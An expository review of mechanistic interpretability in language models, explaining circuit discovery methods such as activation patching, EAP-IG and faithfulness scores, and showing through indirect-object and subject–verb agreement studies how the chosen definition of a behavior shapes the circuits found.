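# How the choice of what counts as one model behavior shapes mechanistic findings

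## What a circuit is and where the choice of behavior enters

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by how its internal parts work. Much of this research is on language models, networks that take in text and assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers often identify a circuit, which is a small subset of the model's parts and connections that they conclude produces a given behavior, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

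Researchers have to decide which behavior to explain before they can look for its circuit. A language model accepts any text, so they have to choose a set of inputs and outputs to treat as one unit of behavior. Most name a task by hand and write a dataset of examples for it. Some explain what the model does on a single prompt. Others use an algorithm to cluster many texts, for instance by how similarly the model processes them, and treat each cluster as a behavior. Some take a category from an evaluation, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and look for the parts of the model that produce whatever the evaluation counts as sycophancy.

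Researchers might have found a different circuit if they had defined the behavior differently. The structure of a reported circuit can reflect the model, the chosen unit of behavior or the method of measurement. These influences are hard to separate because measuring a circuit requires fixing all three at once.

### The model as a graph

Nearly all well-studied language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and keeps a running total, called the residual stream, at each position in the text. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at one position. Each attention head and MLP block takes the current total as input and adds its output to that total. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a raw score,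 or logit, for each possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

Because the stream is a sum, each component receives the outputs of all the components before it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) therefore represents the model as a computation graph. Heads and MLP blocks are the nodes, and an edge runs from each node to every later one. GPT-2 small, with 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, has 32,491 edges. A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input text to the logits.

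Using attention heads and MLP blocks as the units of a circuit is a convention. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the alternatives, which range from whole layers to single neurons and include directions in the model's activity that don't align with any single neuron. It describes a unit's importance as an indirect effect, which is the difference in output between a normal run and a run with that unit set to some other value. The measured effect depends heavily on which other value is used.

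### Patching in a second prompt

The simplest replacement values are zero and the component's average over a dataset. Using either is a form of ablation, and both are imprecise. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The model's internal activity carries several facts at once: the text is English, the landmark is the Colosseum, and the sentence states a location. Zeroing a component spoils the answer if the component matters for any of these facts.

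Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on a second prompt, "The Louvre is in", and saves its internal activity. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt with one component's activity replaced by the saved value, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" toward "Paris". Repeating this for every component shows which ones handle the difference between the two prompts. The prompt with the behavior of interest is called the clean prompt, and the altered one is called the corrupted prompt.

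Researchers can copy activity in either direction between the clean and corrupted runs, and using only one direction can miss parts of the circuit. Copying corrupted activity into the clean run tests whether a component is necessary, while copying clean activity into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. Suppose component C produces the answer only when A and B both work. Corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks the answer, but restoring A alone in a corrupted run has no effect because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A recovers the answer, but corrupting A has no effect because B still works.

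The partner prompt matters at least as much. If the partner is the Louvre sentence, patching finds the parts that deal with the landmark. If it is the Colosseum sentence in Italian, patching finds the parts that track the language, and may miss the machinery for recalling a location because that machinery may do the same thing in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give another pair, "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them reveals components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It misses components that detect that the prompt is about a political leader, or that the answer is a country, however much the model relies on them, because they do the same thing in both runs. They conclude that a patching result supports claims about the model's behavior only on the distribution of prompts used to obtain it.

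### Estimating the effect of every edge

Patching 32,491 edges one at a time, on hundreds of examples, is slow, and larger models have many more edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs of the model and one computation of gradients. For the edge from component u to component v the score is

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL(s)

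Here zᵤ is the output of u on the clean prompt s, and z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted prompt. L is a loss, usually the output measure with its sign reversed. The gradient ∇ᵥL(s) measures how fast the loss changes, on the clean prompt, with small changes in the input to v. The score multiplies the change in u's output by this gradient, so it estimates the change in the loss by assuming the gradient stays constant.

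EAP's estimate fails where the output measure is locally flat in a component's activity. Say the activity is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the output measure rises one-for-one with the activity until the activity reaches 1, then levels off. Actually patching the activity from 2 to 0 lowers the measure by 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

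Hanna and colleagues repair this with integrated gradients, an older technique that averages slopes along a path. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the clean and corrupted inputs in several proportions and takes the gradient at each blend:

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/N) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(s′ + (k/N)(s − s′)), for k = 1 to N

They use N = 5. In the toy case, if the activity moves evenly with the blend, the five stops lie at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The output measure has a slope of 1 at two of them and 0 at the other three, so the average slope is 0.4. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives an estimated effect of 0.8, close to the true effect of 1.

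### Faithfulness and overlap

A list of high-scoring edges is only a candidate. To test it, researchers run the model on clean prompts, leave the circuit's edges alone, and replace everything else with corrupted activity. If the behavior survives, the circuit is faithful. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, define the score as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

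where m is the output measure, C the circuit, G the full model (they write N) and ∅ the model with every component ablated. The measure is usually a logit difference: the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer that the corrupted prompt calls for. Suppose the full model favors the right answer by 3.0, and the fully ablated model favors the wrong one by 1.0, so that m(∅) = −1.0. A circuit that reaches 2.2 has a faithfulness of (2.2 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.8.

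Faithfulness can exceed 1. Some components push against the right answer, and a circuit without them might reach 3.4, for a faithfulness of 1.1. Whether that makes it a better circuit depends on the researcher's aim. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues observe that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two aims, finding the parts that help performance and capturing every part that has an effect, helpful or not. They therefore use two scores, both based on a plot of faithfulness against circuit size. The performance score is the area under the curve, and the fidelity score is the area between the curve and 1. An open competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) has since ranked methods by the area under the curve.

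Researchers usually compare two circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts the circuits share divided by the number of distinct parts in either. If one circuit has ten heads, another has eight, and they share six, there are twelve distinct heads and the index is 6/12, or 0.5.

An overlap index of 0.5 means little without a baseline. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that the circuits for any two of their tasks had a node overlap of at least about 0.25, while edge overlap was usually only 0.05 to 0.15. An edge overlap of 0.4 was a sign of closely related tasks. Overlap also doesn't show whether one circuit can perform another's task. Their circuits for naming a country from its capital and for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals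 circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is symmetric, so it can't capture this difference, which probably arises because the category circuit is much larger. A transfer test, which runs a circuit on examples other than the ones used to find it, is more informative than overlap.

### Where the analyst decides

A researcher using these tools together names a task, builds a dataset, picks corrupted prompts and an output measure, averages the edge scores over the examples, and keeps the top edges. The scores come from the model's computation, but nearly everything else in this routine is a decision about what counts as the behavior.

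The choice of behavior enters when researchers name the task they will study. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey by researchers from many laboratories, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) call this step "concept-based" because the task's boundaries are the ones people find natural. They also point out that researchers have tended to choose tasks that are easy to define and study, which they call streetlight interpretability, and that attempts on less convenient behaviors have gone worse. Circuit studies of convenient tasks may therefore make models look tidier than they are.

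The dataset usually covers a narrower behavior than the name suggests. For arithmetic, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues put each pair of numbers into six sentence templates so that the result would not depend on one wording. Many studies use fewer templates. Filtering narrows the behavior further, and is harder to notice. Hanna and colleagues removed from their category task the examples that GPT-2 small did badly on, which left 198. This is sensible, because there is no point in explaining an ability the model lacks, but the behavior being studied is now "categories that GPT-2 small gets right".

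Then come the corrupted prompts. Take the standard example of indirect object identification, "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the model should say "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt it:

- Change the giver from John to Mary, and patching traces both the identity and the position of the indirect object.
- Swap the two names throughout ("Mary and John went to the store. Mary gave"), and it traces the identity but not the position, because the answer is now John but still the second name.
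- Make the giver a third person, Alice, and it traces whether the model has noticed a repeated name at all.

All of these go by the same task name. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues therefore write that the corrupted input "defines the task to a large extent", and they fix the pairing of clean and corrupted prompts in their benchmark so that nobody can vary it by accident. Hanna and colleagues define a task entirely by its pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and an output measure.

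The output measure also affects which components appear to matter. If the measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", a component that raises both logits equally scores zero, even though it may be what makes the model produce a name instead of a word like "the". A measure of change in the whole output distribution, such as Kullback–Leibler divergence, would detect this effect. On the indirect-object task, Hanna and colleagues' gradient-based circuits stalled at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when the scores came from the logit difference, while circuits from real patching soon passed 0.8. This gap did not appear when the loss was Kullback–Leibler divergence.

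Averaging an edge's effect over a dataset assumes that the examples belong together. Suppose one edge raises the right answer by 2 on half the dataset and lowers it by 2 on the other half, while another raises it by 0.5 throughout. The first edge averages zero and drops out, while the second stays in. If the researcher had treated the two halves as separate behaviors, the first edge would have ranked above the second in both circuits. Sharkey and colleagues report evidence that this problem matters in practice. Performance varies so much within a task that a circuit can approximate the average over the dataset well and any individual example poorly. In the BlackboxNLP competition, techniques that filtered out components with unstable contributions did particularly well. Such filters favor components with a consistent role across the dataset, which is reasonable if the dataset contains one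 behavior but can remove components that matter if it contains several.

Which edges end up in the circuit depends mostly on method. Hanna and colleagues ranked edges by absolute score, which keeps edges that hurt performance, chose among them by a greedy search, and aimed for circuits with 1 to 2 percent of the edges and at least 85 percent of the performance. Other studies use different methods. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, re-examined published circuits and found that small, reasonable-looking changes to how the rest of the model is ablated often produce significantly different faithfulness scores. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, likewise found that patching is sensitive to details of method. Even with the task held fixed, EAP's circuits for subject–verb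 agreement were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges, a problem EAP-IG avoided. So a difference between two published circuits need not reflect a difference in behavior.

The routine starts from a behavioral definition, which groups cases by what an outside observer can see, and aims at a mechanistic one, which groups them by how they work inside. The two definitions can pick out different cases even when they share a name, which causes trouble later. Researchers have defined an "induction head" behaviorally, as an attention head that scores highly on certain tests with repeated random text, and mechanistically, as a head that copies earlier text by working with another head in a particular way. Many heads that pass the behavioral test also do other things. Behavioral definitions are easier to check and can be used before anyone understands the category, but correct mechanistic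 definitions predict more about new cases. A dataset labeled "subject–verb agreement" is defined behaviorally, and research has to find out whether one mechanism lies behind it.

### Three video games and 3,510 transistors

An experiment from outside AI shows how a unit of behavior can lead analysis astray. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understand completely. The chip ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. They used a simulation detailed enough to run real games, in which they could damage any of 3,510 transistors. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the "behaviors".

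They forced each transistor's input high in turn, which left it stuck in the "on" state, and checked whether the system got far enough to draw the first frame of each game. If no frame appeared, they counted the function as lost. Damage to 1,565 of the transistors had no effect. Damage to 1,560 stopped all the games, 200 stopped two of them, and 186 stopped exactly one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

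The 186 transistors implement simple functions, such as adders, that are not specific to any one game. Jonas and Kording call the finding that they are Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall transistors "grossly misleading", and they think the apparent specialization is unlikely to carry over to other games.

Lesioning any one of the 186 transistors does stop one game and spare the other two. But "specific to Donkey Kong" only means specific among the three games tested. With more games, some of the 186 would turn out to be needed for a fourth game as well, and some of the 1,565 idle transistors might turn out to be needed for one of the added games. The simulator was also too slow for anyone to play, so "Donkey Kong" meant only that the game started up and reached its first picture.

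Jonas and Kording partly blame the choice of behavior. They write that the lesions could have been more meaningful if they had been able to make the chip repeat a single mathematical operation at every step. They can say this because they know the chip contains adders, whereas nobody has a comparable list of components for a language model. Even a clean result would not have satisfied them, because they consider locating a function only the barest beginning of understanding it.

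The analogy is imperfect because jamming a transistor is closer to zeroing an attention head than to patching in a matched prompt, and a good corrupted prompt can isolate one operation, while a whole game involves hundreds. But the point about lists still holds, since a head that matters for one task out of three is specific only relative to those three.

### Mechanisms of what?

A circuit can change with the chosen behavior without being an artifact, according to a well-developed tradition in the philosophy of science. Carl Craver, James Tabery and Phyllis Illari describe this tradition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Mechanisms in Science* (2015, revised 2024). Most of these philosophers now define a mechanism as parts whose organized activities are responsible for some phenomenon. The entry states that "All mechanisms are mechanisms of some phenomenon", and relevance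 to the phenomenon determines what belongs to the mechanism. Explaining a different phenomenon therefore generally requires dividing the same system into different parts. A physiologist who explains how the heart pumps and another who explains why it makes a sound will list different parts of the organ, and both lists can be correct.

This does not make mechanisms arbitrary. Craver and his co-authors insist that mechanisms are not mere fictions, and distinguish a sketch of how parts might produce a phenomenon from an account, accurate enough for the purpose, of how they actually do. Craver has also proposed a test called mutual manipulability, under which a part belongs to a mechanism if changing the part changes the phenomenon and changing the phenomenon changes the part. Circuit researchers do something similar when they patch an attention head and observe the output, then swap the prompt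 and observe the head. Critics reply that the test can at best provide evidence that a part belongs, and cannot define belonging, because some parts that plainly belong fail it.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, apply this tradition to neural networks. They argue that finding a mechanism typically starts with a careful description of the phenomenon, including edge cases and how it breaks down, and that interpretability researchers have undervalued this behavioral work. They also question the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. They think researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and that different decompositions may suit different purposes.

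Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the network instead. They argue that a network that generalizes to new cases has picked up structure from its training data, and that its internal computation amounts to an implicit explanation of its outputs, which researchers can extract. A proposed explanation is behaviorally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activity layer by layer. Ordinary circuit faithfulness, as in the formula above, measures only outputs, so a circuit could score 1.0 and still misrepresent the steps that produce them.

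The two positions are more similar than they appear. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness over a data distribution, so someone must choose the data before asking whether an explanation fits. They also grant that explanations are laden with theory and values, because what counts as a good one depends on the interpreter's concepts and intended use. But they hold that once the data are fixed, there is a single idealized explanation to be found, whereas Williams and colleagues see no reason to expect a unique answer. This disagreement is partly empirical, and cases in which several circuits serve one fixed task are relevant to it.

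When interpreting circuits, the first position seems right that a circuit's dependence on the chosen behavior is not a defect in itself. The problem arises when the behavior's name covers more than the examples did. On either view, a circuit for "subject–verb agreement" found with one sentence pattern counts only as a circuit for that pattern until a transfer test shows that it also works on other sentences.

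How wide a range of inputs one behavior should cover depends on how the findings will be used. Sharkey and colleagues note that monitoring a model for one kind of behavior may require understanding it only on a narrow range of inputs, while formally verifying it might require the whole range. They doubt that picking a task first and then studying how the model performs it is a good way to reverse engineer the model, and suggest that it may be worth learning the division into tasks instead of imposing it. An algorithm that learned this division would still need some measure of which examples are alike. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the more general point that no unsupervised method works without prior assumptions about the structure it is looking for.

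## One hand-picked task in several wordings: naming the indirect object

Indirect object identification is one of the most studied tasks in circuit research. A model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". John, the subject of the last clause, appears twice, while Mary, the indirect object, appears once. To a person, the problem stays the same if the sentence opens with "After" instead of "When", or if John's name comes before Mary's. Researchers can therefore change the wording and check whether the circuit stays the same.

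### The original circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small. They generated prompts from 15 templates, filling the slots with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the model ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3 percent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

They chose the task partly because a simple algorithm solves it:

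1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

To find the circuit they worked backward from the output, using a form of patching that alters only the route from one head to chosen later parts of the model. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. Three of the classes roughly match the three steps:

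- **Duplicate token heads** act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John", meaning that they draw information from that position, and pass on the fact that the name has occurred before.
- **S-inhibition heads** (S for subject) act at the final word, "to", where the model makes its prediction. They attend to the second "John" and reduce the attention that later heads pay to John.
- **Name mover heads** also act at "to". They attend to a name earlier in the sentence and copy it to the output. With John suppressed, they mostly copy "Mary".

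Previous token heads and induction heads together do the same job as the duplicate token heads, but in a different way. Negative name movers lower the score of whatever name they attend to, which may keep the model from being overconfident. Backup name movers contribute little until the regular ones are disabled. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the regular name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because the backups took over.

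The heads don't match the three-step algorithm exactly. The S-inhibition heads transmit both which name is repeated and where it first occurs. The position has the larger effect, but the algorithm doesn't use it. The circuit also covers only attention, because Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running throughout.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested its circuit by replacing the activity of each head outside the circuit with that head's average over prompts with three unrelated names. No name repeats in those prompts, so the average contained no information about which name to suppress. The paper averaged separately for each template and each position in the sentence to preserve the grammar. With the other heads replaced this way, the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's logit difference.

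A harder test removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09 in logit difference, almost as large as the original effect. The circuit could do the task but left out other ways the model had of doing it.

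### Prompts that should defeat the algorithm

If both names repeat, the algorithm removes both, leaving no name to output. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small's average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name the higher logit on 23 percent of the prompts. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the model was wrong on only 0.4 percent, so the extra length did not cause the drop. The algorithm accounts for the drop but not for the 77 percent of prompts that the model still got right, which Wang and colleagues left unexplained. They did notice that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well, which could not happen in the prompts they had analyzed.

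In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the circuit itself on such prompts. Their DoubleIO prompts (IO stands for indirect object) insert "Mary was happy", and their TripleIO prompts also insert "Mary sat on a bench". They generated 200 prompts of each kind and computed faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

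| | Original task | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference of the full model | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Logit difference of the original circuit | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Faithfulness of the original circuit | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

The model does worse with each added "Mary", while the circuit does about as well as before. On TripleIO prompts "Mary" is the most repeated name, so the circuit's supposed algorithm, which suppresses the most repeated name, would give the wrong answer. Yet the 26-head circuit's logit difference on these prompts is slightly higher than on the original task and two and a half times the whole model's.

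### How ablation supplied the answer

Nainani and colleagues traced this result to the ablation. They call the effect "S2 hacking", after the label S2 for the second occurrence of the subject. On a DoubleIO prompt it works as follows:

1. The original circuit includes connections into the duplicate token heads from the second "John" only. Wang and colleagues had left out the connections from other words because, with only one repeated name, those connections hardly affected the answer.
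2. A DoubleIO prompt has two repeated names. In the full model, duplicate token head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0, counting from zero) responds about equally to both.
3. Running the circuit alone means replacing everything outside it with average activity. This includes the connection from the second "Mary", so the information that Mary repeats disappears. The information that John repeats gets through.
4. Induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 now favor John's repetition too. So does S-inhibition head 8.6, which attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model but more than twice as much to "John" in the circuit.
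5. The name movers therefore avoid John and copy "Mary".

The second "John" is always the wrong answer in these datasets. The ablation leaves it as the only repeated name that the circuit can detect, which in effect marks it as the name to suppress. The original prompts could not have revealed this, because they contain no other repeated name to hide. When Nainani and colleagues compared the heads' attention on the old and new prompts, it mostly shifted by less than 0.05 inside the circuit, because the ablation gave the heads something close to an ordinary prompt. In the full model, the name movers' attention shifted considerably more.

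Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits that did match the model on the new prompts by restoring the missing connections one word at a time. Restoring those from the second "Mary" added ten edges and lowered the circuit's logit difference on DoubleIO prompts from 2.722 to 1.621, for a faithfulness of 0.765. On TripleIO prompts, adding ten more edges from the third "Mary" gave a faithfulness of 0.778. The added edges lead the S-inhibition heads to suppress the right answer, as they do in the model, so the circuit performs the task worse but matches the model better.

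The new circuits keep all 26 heads and all 110 edges of the original. One has 120 edges and the other has 130, so the overlap is 92 percent and 85 percent. These figures are high partly because the procedure began with the original circuit and added to it. Nainani and colleagues also repeated the backward search from the output and found the same heads in the same roles, which is better evidence for reuse. But circuits with high overlap could still behave differently, since ten edges out of 120 were enough to move faithfulness from well above 1 to well below it.

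It is only partly clear how the full model chooses between two repeated names. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 strongly favor the second "John" even without ablation, which helps explain why the model usually succeeds. Both the model and the DoubleIO circuit do better when the indirect object comes first, a difference hidden by averaging over both orders. Head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name comes first.

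### A separate circuit for each prompt

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid averaging by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method, ACC++, explains why an attention head attends where it does. A head scores how well the current position matches each earlier one. This score depends on certain directions in the model's activity, which can be computed from the head's weights. A "signal", in their terms, is what one earlier component contributes along one of these directions. ACC++ removes signals, starting with the most important, until the head's attention to the chosen word falls below a threshold. The removed signals become the circuit's edges, and the method repeats the procedure on the heads that produced them. It needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompt, so the result doesn't depend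 on the choice of corrupted prompt, although it does depend on the threshold.

They applied it to indirect-object prompts in 15 wordings and both name orders. In ABBA prompts, the answer is the first name mentioned, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". In BABA prompts, it is the second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". They kept the prompts that the model answered correctly, measured the overlap between every pair of circuits, and ran a clustering algorithm on the results.

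In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two clusters, one for each name order, with no clear subdivision by wording. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording. A dataset with one name order and many wordings would therefore involve fairly uniform circuits in GPT-2 small but a mixture of circuits in Pythia-160M, and nobody could tell this from the prompts alone.

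The two GPT-2 clusters have many signals in common, and name mover head 9.9 copies the right name in both, but it finds that name using very different signals. In the Jack and Kelly prompt, four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automated labeling system described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. When the answer is the first of the two names, it can't be the second item of a pair, and the circuit relies on more generic cues about parallel structure.

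This may seem to conflict with the finding that all the heads carry over between prompt variants, mostly because the researchers count different things. Nainani and colleagues compare heads and the connections between them, while Franco and colleagues also distinguish the directions along which those heads communicate. Two circuits with identical heads can therefore differ greatly on the second measure. Franco and colleagues found the same contrast when they translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese for a multilingual model, mGPT. Many components were the same across languages, but the circuits clustered first by name order and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, although four languages give only six pairs to compare.

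The split by name order is better supported than the interpretation about second items. The clustering doesn't use the labels, and the importance of order fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the name movers depend more on position than on identity. One language model generates the labels from example texts, and another scores them. About 63 percent of the GPT-2 signals passed a statistical test of whether the label picked out strong examples better than random ones. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. ACC++ also stops at MLP blocks, so it can't show why a block sent the signal it did.

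### Two groups of templates for subject–verb agreement

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports a similar dependence on wording with the more usual method of scoring every edge against a corrupted prompt. Its main example is subject–verb agreement, in which "The book on the table" takes a singular verb and "The books on the table" takes a plural one.

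A difference between two circuits could come from the wording or from noise in the measurement, and the noise is considerable. EAP-IG can return a noticeably different circuit when researchers draw a new batch of examples from the same distribution. Wu and colleagues attribute part of this to its use of an average gradient, which is accurate only if the activity changes at an even rate between the corrupted input and the clean one. Their alternative, CEAP, pairs each gradient with the change that occurs at that step:

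score = Σₖ (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ) · ∂M/∂a (evaluated at step k)

where a is the activity and M the output measure. Suppose the activity rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3 over three equal stretches of the path, and the output responds with a slope of 1, then 0, then 1. The real effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, or 2/3, and CEAP gives exactly that. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 5/3 by the average slope of 2/3 and gets 10/9. It would rank this edge above another whose real effect is 1. (The paper's own figures for this example are three times too large for both edges, which leaves the ranking unchanged.)

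Wu and colleagues tested CEAP and EAP-IG on four models and three tasks. From about 10,000 examples they drew four batches of 1,000, found a circuit from each, and measured how much the circuits overlapped. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, so some of the variation that earlier researchers saw between circuits came from the scoring method. However, CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful, that is, better at reproducing the behavior.

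To compare wordings, they then used CEAP to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 agreement prompts, built from 15 sentence patterns with a singular and a plural version of each. They made the circuits large enough that faithfulness was, on average, within 0.2 of 1. The circuits fell into two groups. Circuits in the same group overlapped substantially, but those in different groups shared almost no edges, no more than Hanna and colleagues usually found between circuits for different tasks in the same model.

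One possible reason is that the listed templates place the subject at different distances from the verb. In some, the verb agrees with the word right before it, as in "The teachers the parent", which could continue "knows". In others, it agrees with an earlier noun, as in "The book from the shelves". Attention heads have to carry an earlier noun's number forward to the position where the model predicts the verb, whereas the number of a noun right before the verb is already there. If the two groups divide along this line, "subject–verb agreement" covers two obviously different problems, and separate circuits for them would be unsurprising.

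Wu and colleagues conclude more broadly that a comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal", because a task can be expressed in unlimited templates and the model uses different circuits for different templates. They add that changing a task's circuit can't reliably control the model, because users will phrase the task in ways that the researchers never tested.

Nearly all the evidence for this is structural overlap, not transfer. It doesn't show that a circuit from one group fails on prompts from the other, because two circuits for one fixed task can overlap very little and still both be faithful. Wu and colleagues do report one transfer test, between "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent", whose circuits have an overlap of 0.126. On the teachers prompt, the senators circuit gave the wrong verb form a higher probability than the right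 one. The probability of the right form minus that of the wrong one was −0.224, compared with 0.120 for the full model. The teachers circuit worked fairly well on the senators prompt, where the difference was 0.257, compared with 0.353 for the full model. The same low overlap therefore went with failure in one direction and partial success in the other, and we can't tell from one pair which is more common.

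The argument from unlimited templates is also weaker than it looks, because the agreement templates produced two groups of circuits rather than one circuit per template. If most new wordings fell into existing groups, a few circuits might cover the task. The results are a good reason to check before averaging over templates, but they don't show that a complete account is impossible.

### Sparse training does not clearly merge the circuits

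A model might be trained to use one circuit for all wordings. Leo Gao and colleagues built transformers for Python code with mostly zero weights, and found that these models have smaller task circuits than ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues asked whether this was because the circuits for different templates had merged.

They used two coding tasks: closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and predicting what follows "else" as opposed to "elif". They compared an ordinary, dense model with a sparse one that performed similarly overall and had 3.7 million nonzero parameters out of 110 million. On the quotation-mark task, the average overlap between circuits for different templates was 0.37 in the dense model and 0.31 in the sparse one. On the "else"/"elif" task, it was 0.39 in both. If sparsity had merged the circuits, the sparse model should have had clearly higher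 overlap.

Among the sparse models, the overlap rose as the number of nonzero weights fell. As that number fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million, the overlap rose from 0.31 to 0.34 on the quotation-mark task and from 0.36 to 0.45 on the other. But the overlap between circuits for the two tasks rose about as much. A model with fewer weights may have to use the same parts for more purposes, which would raise every kind of overlap without making the circuit for a task unique.

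### Studying templates instead of tasks

Some researchers have responded to these findings by treating each template as a separate behavior. This fits the evidence from GPT-2 small and gives cleaner averages, but they still have to decide which differences in wording create a new template. They have to examine each model to do so, because the important difference is name order in GPT-2 small and surface wording in Pythia-160M.

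Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of examples that engage the same circuit. They acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to predict which templates belong together. Under this definition every task has a single circuit, so the definition can't be used to find out whether a task in the ordinary sense has one. The result would also depend on how researchers compare circuits. The two name orders would belong to the same task if researchers compared heads, but to different tasks if they compared signals.

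### Studying single prompts

Another response is to explain one prompt at a time. The best-known tool for this is the attribution graph, introduced by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a second network to reproduce the output of the model's MLP blocks using features, only a few of which are active at any time and many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. They then replace the MLP blocks with this network and trace how the active features affect one another and the output. For example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each contributing a letter.

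The largest substitute for an 18-layer test model picked the same next token as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add a correction for each prompt they study, which makes the outputs match exactly. The mechanisms could still differ, so they also perturb features and check whether the original model responds as the graph predicts. It generally did, with some deviations.

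Attribution graphs also hold the attention patterns fixed at their values on the prompt, so they can show what information moved from one word to another, but not why a head attended where it did. This would be a serious omission for indirect objects, because the choice between Mary and John depends mainly on where the name movers attend. A graph could show "Mary" reaching the output without showing what kept "John" from doing so. ACC++ addresses why heads attend where they do, but it leaves out what happens inside the MLP blocks, which attribution graphs are designed to explain.

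Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, look for single-prompt circuits in the original model, without a substitute network. Their first attempts show why researchers average over many prompts. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, a circuit of 1,000 edges found from many prompts recovered about 65 percent of the model's performance. Circuits of the same size found from single prompts, each tested on its own prompt, recovered less than 50 percent on average. On astronomy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, a quarter of those in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to do better than a random selection. Wu and Barez blame gradient noise, which averaging reduces, and the scoring of edges one by one, which ignores how they act in combination.

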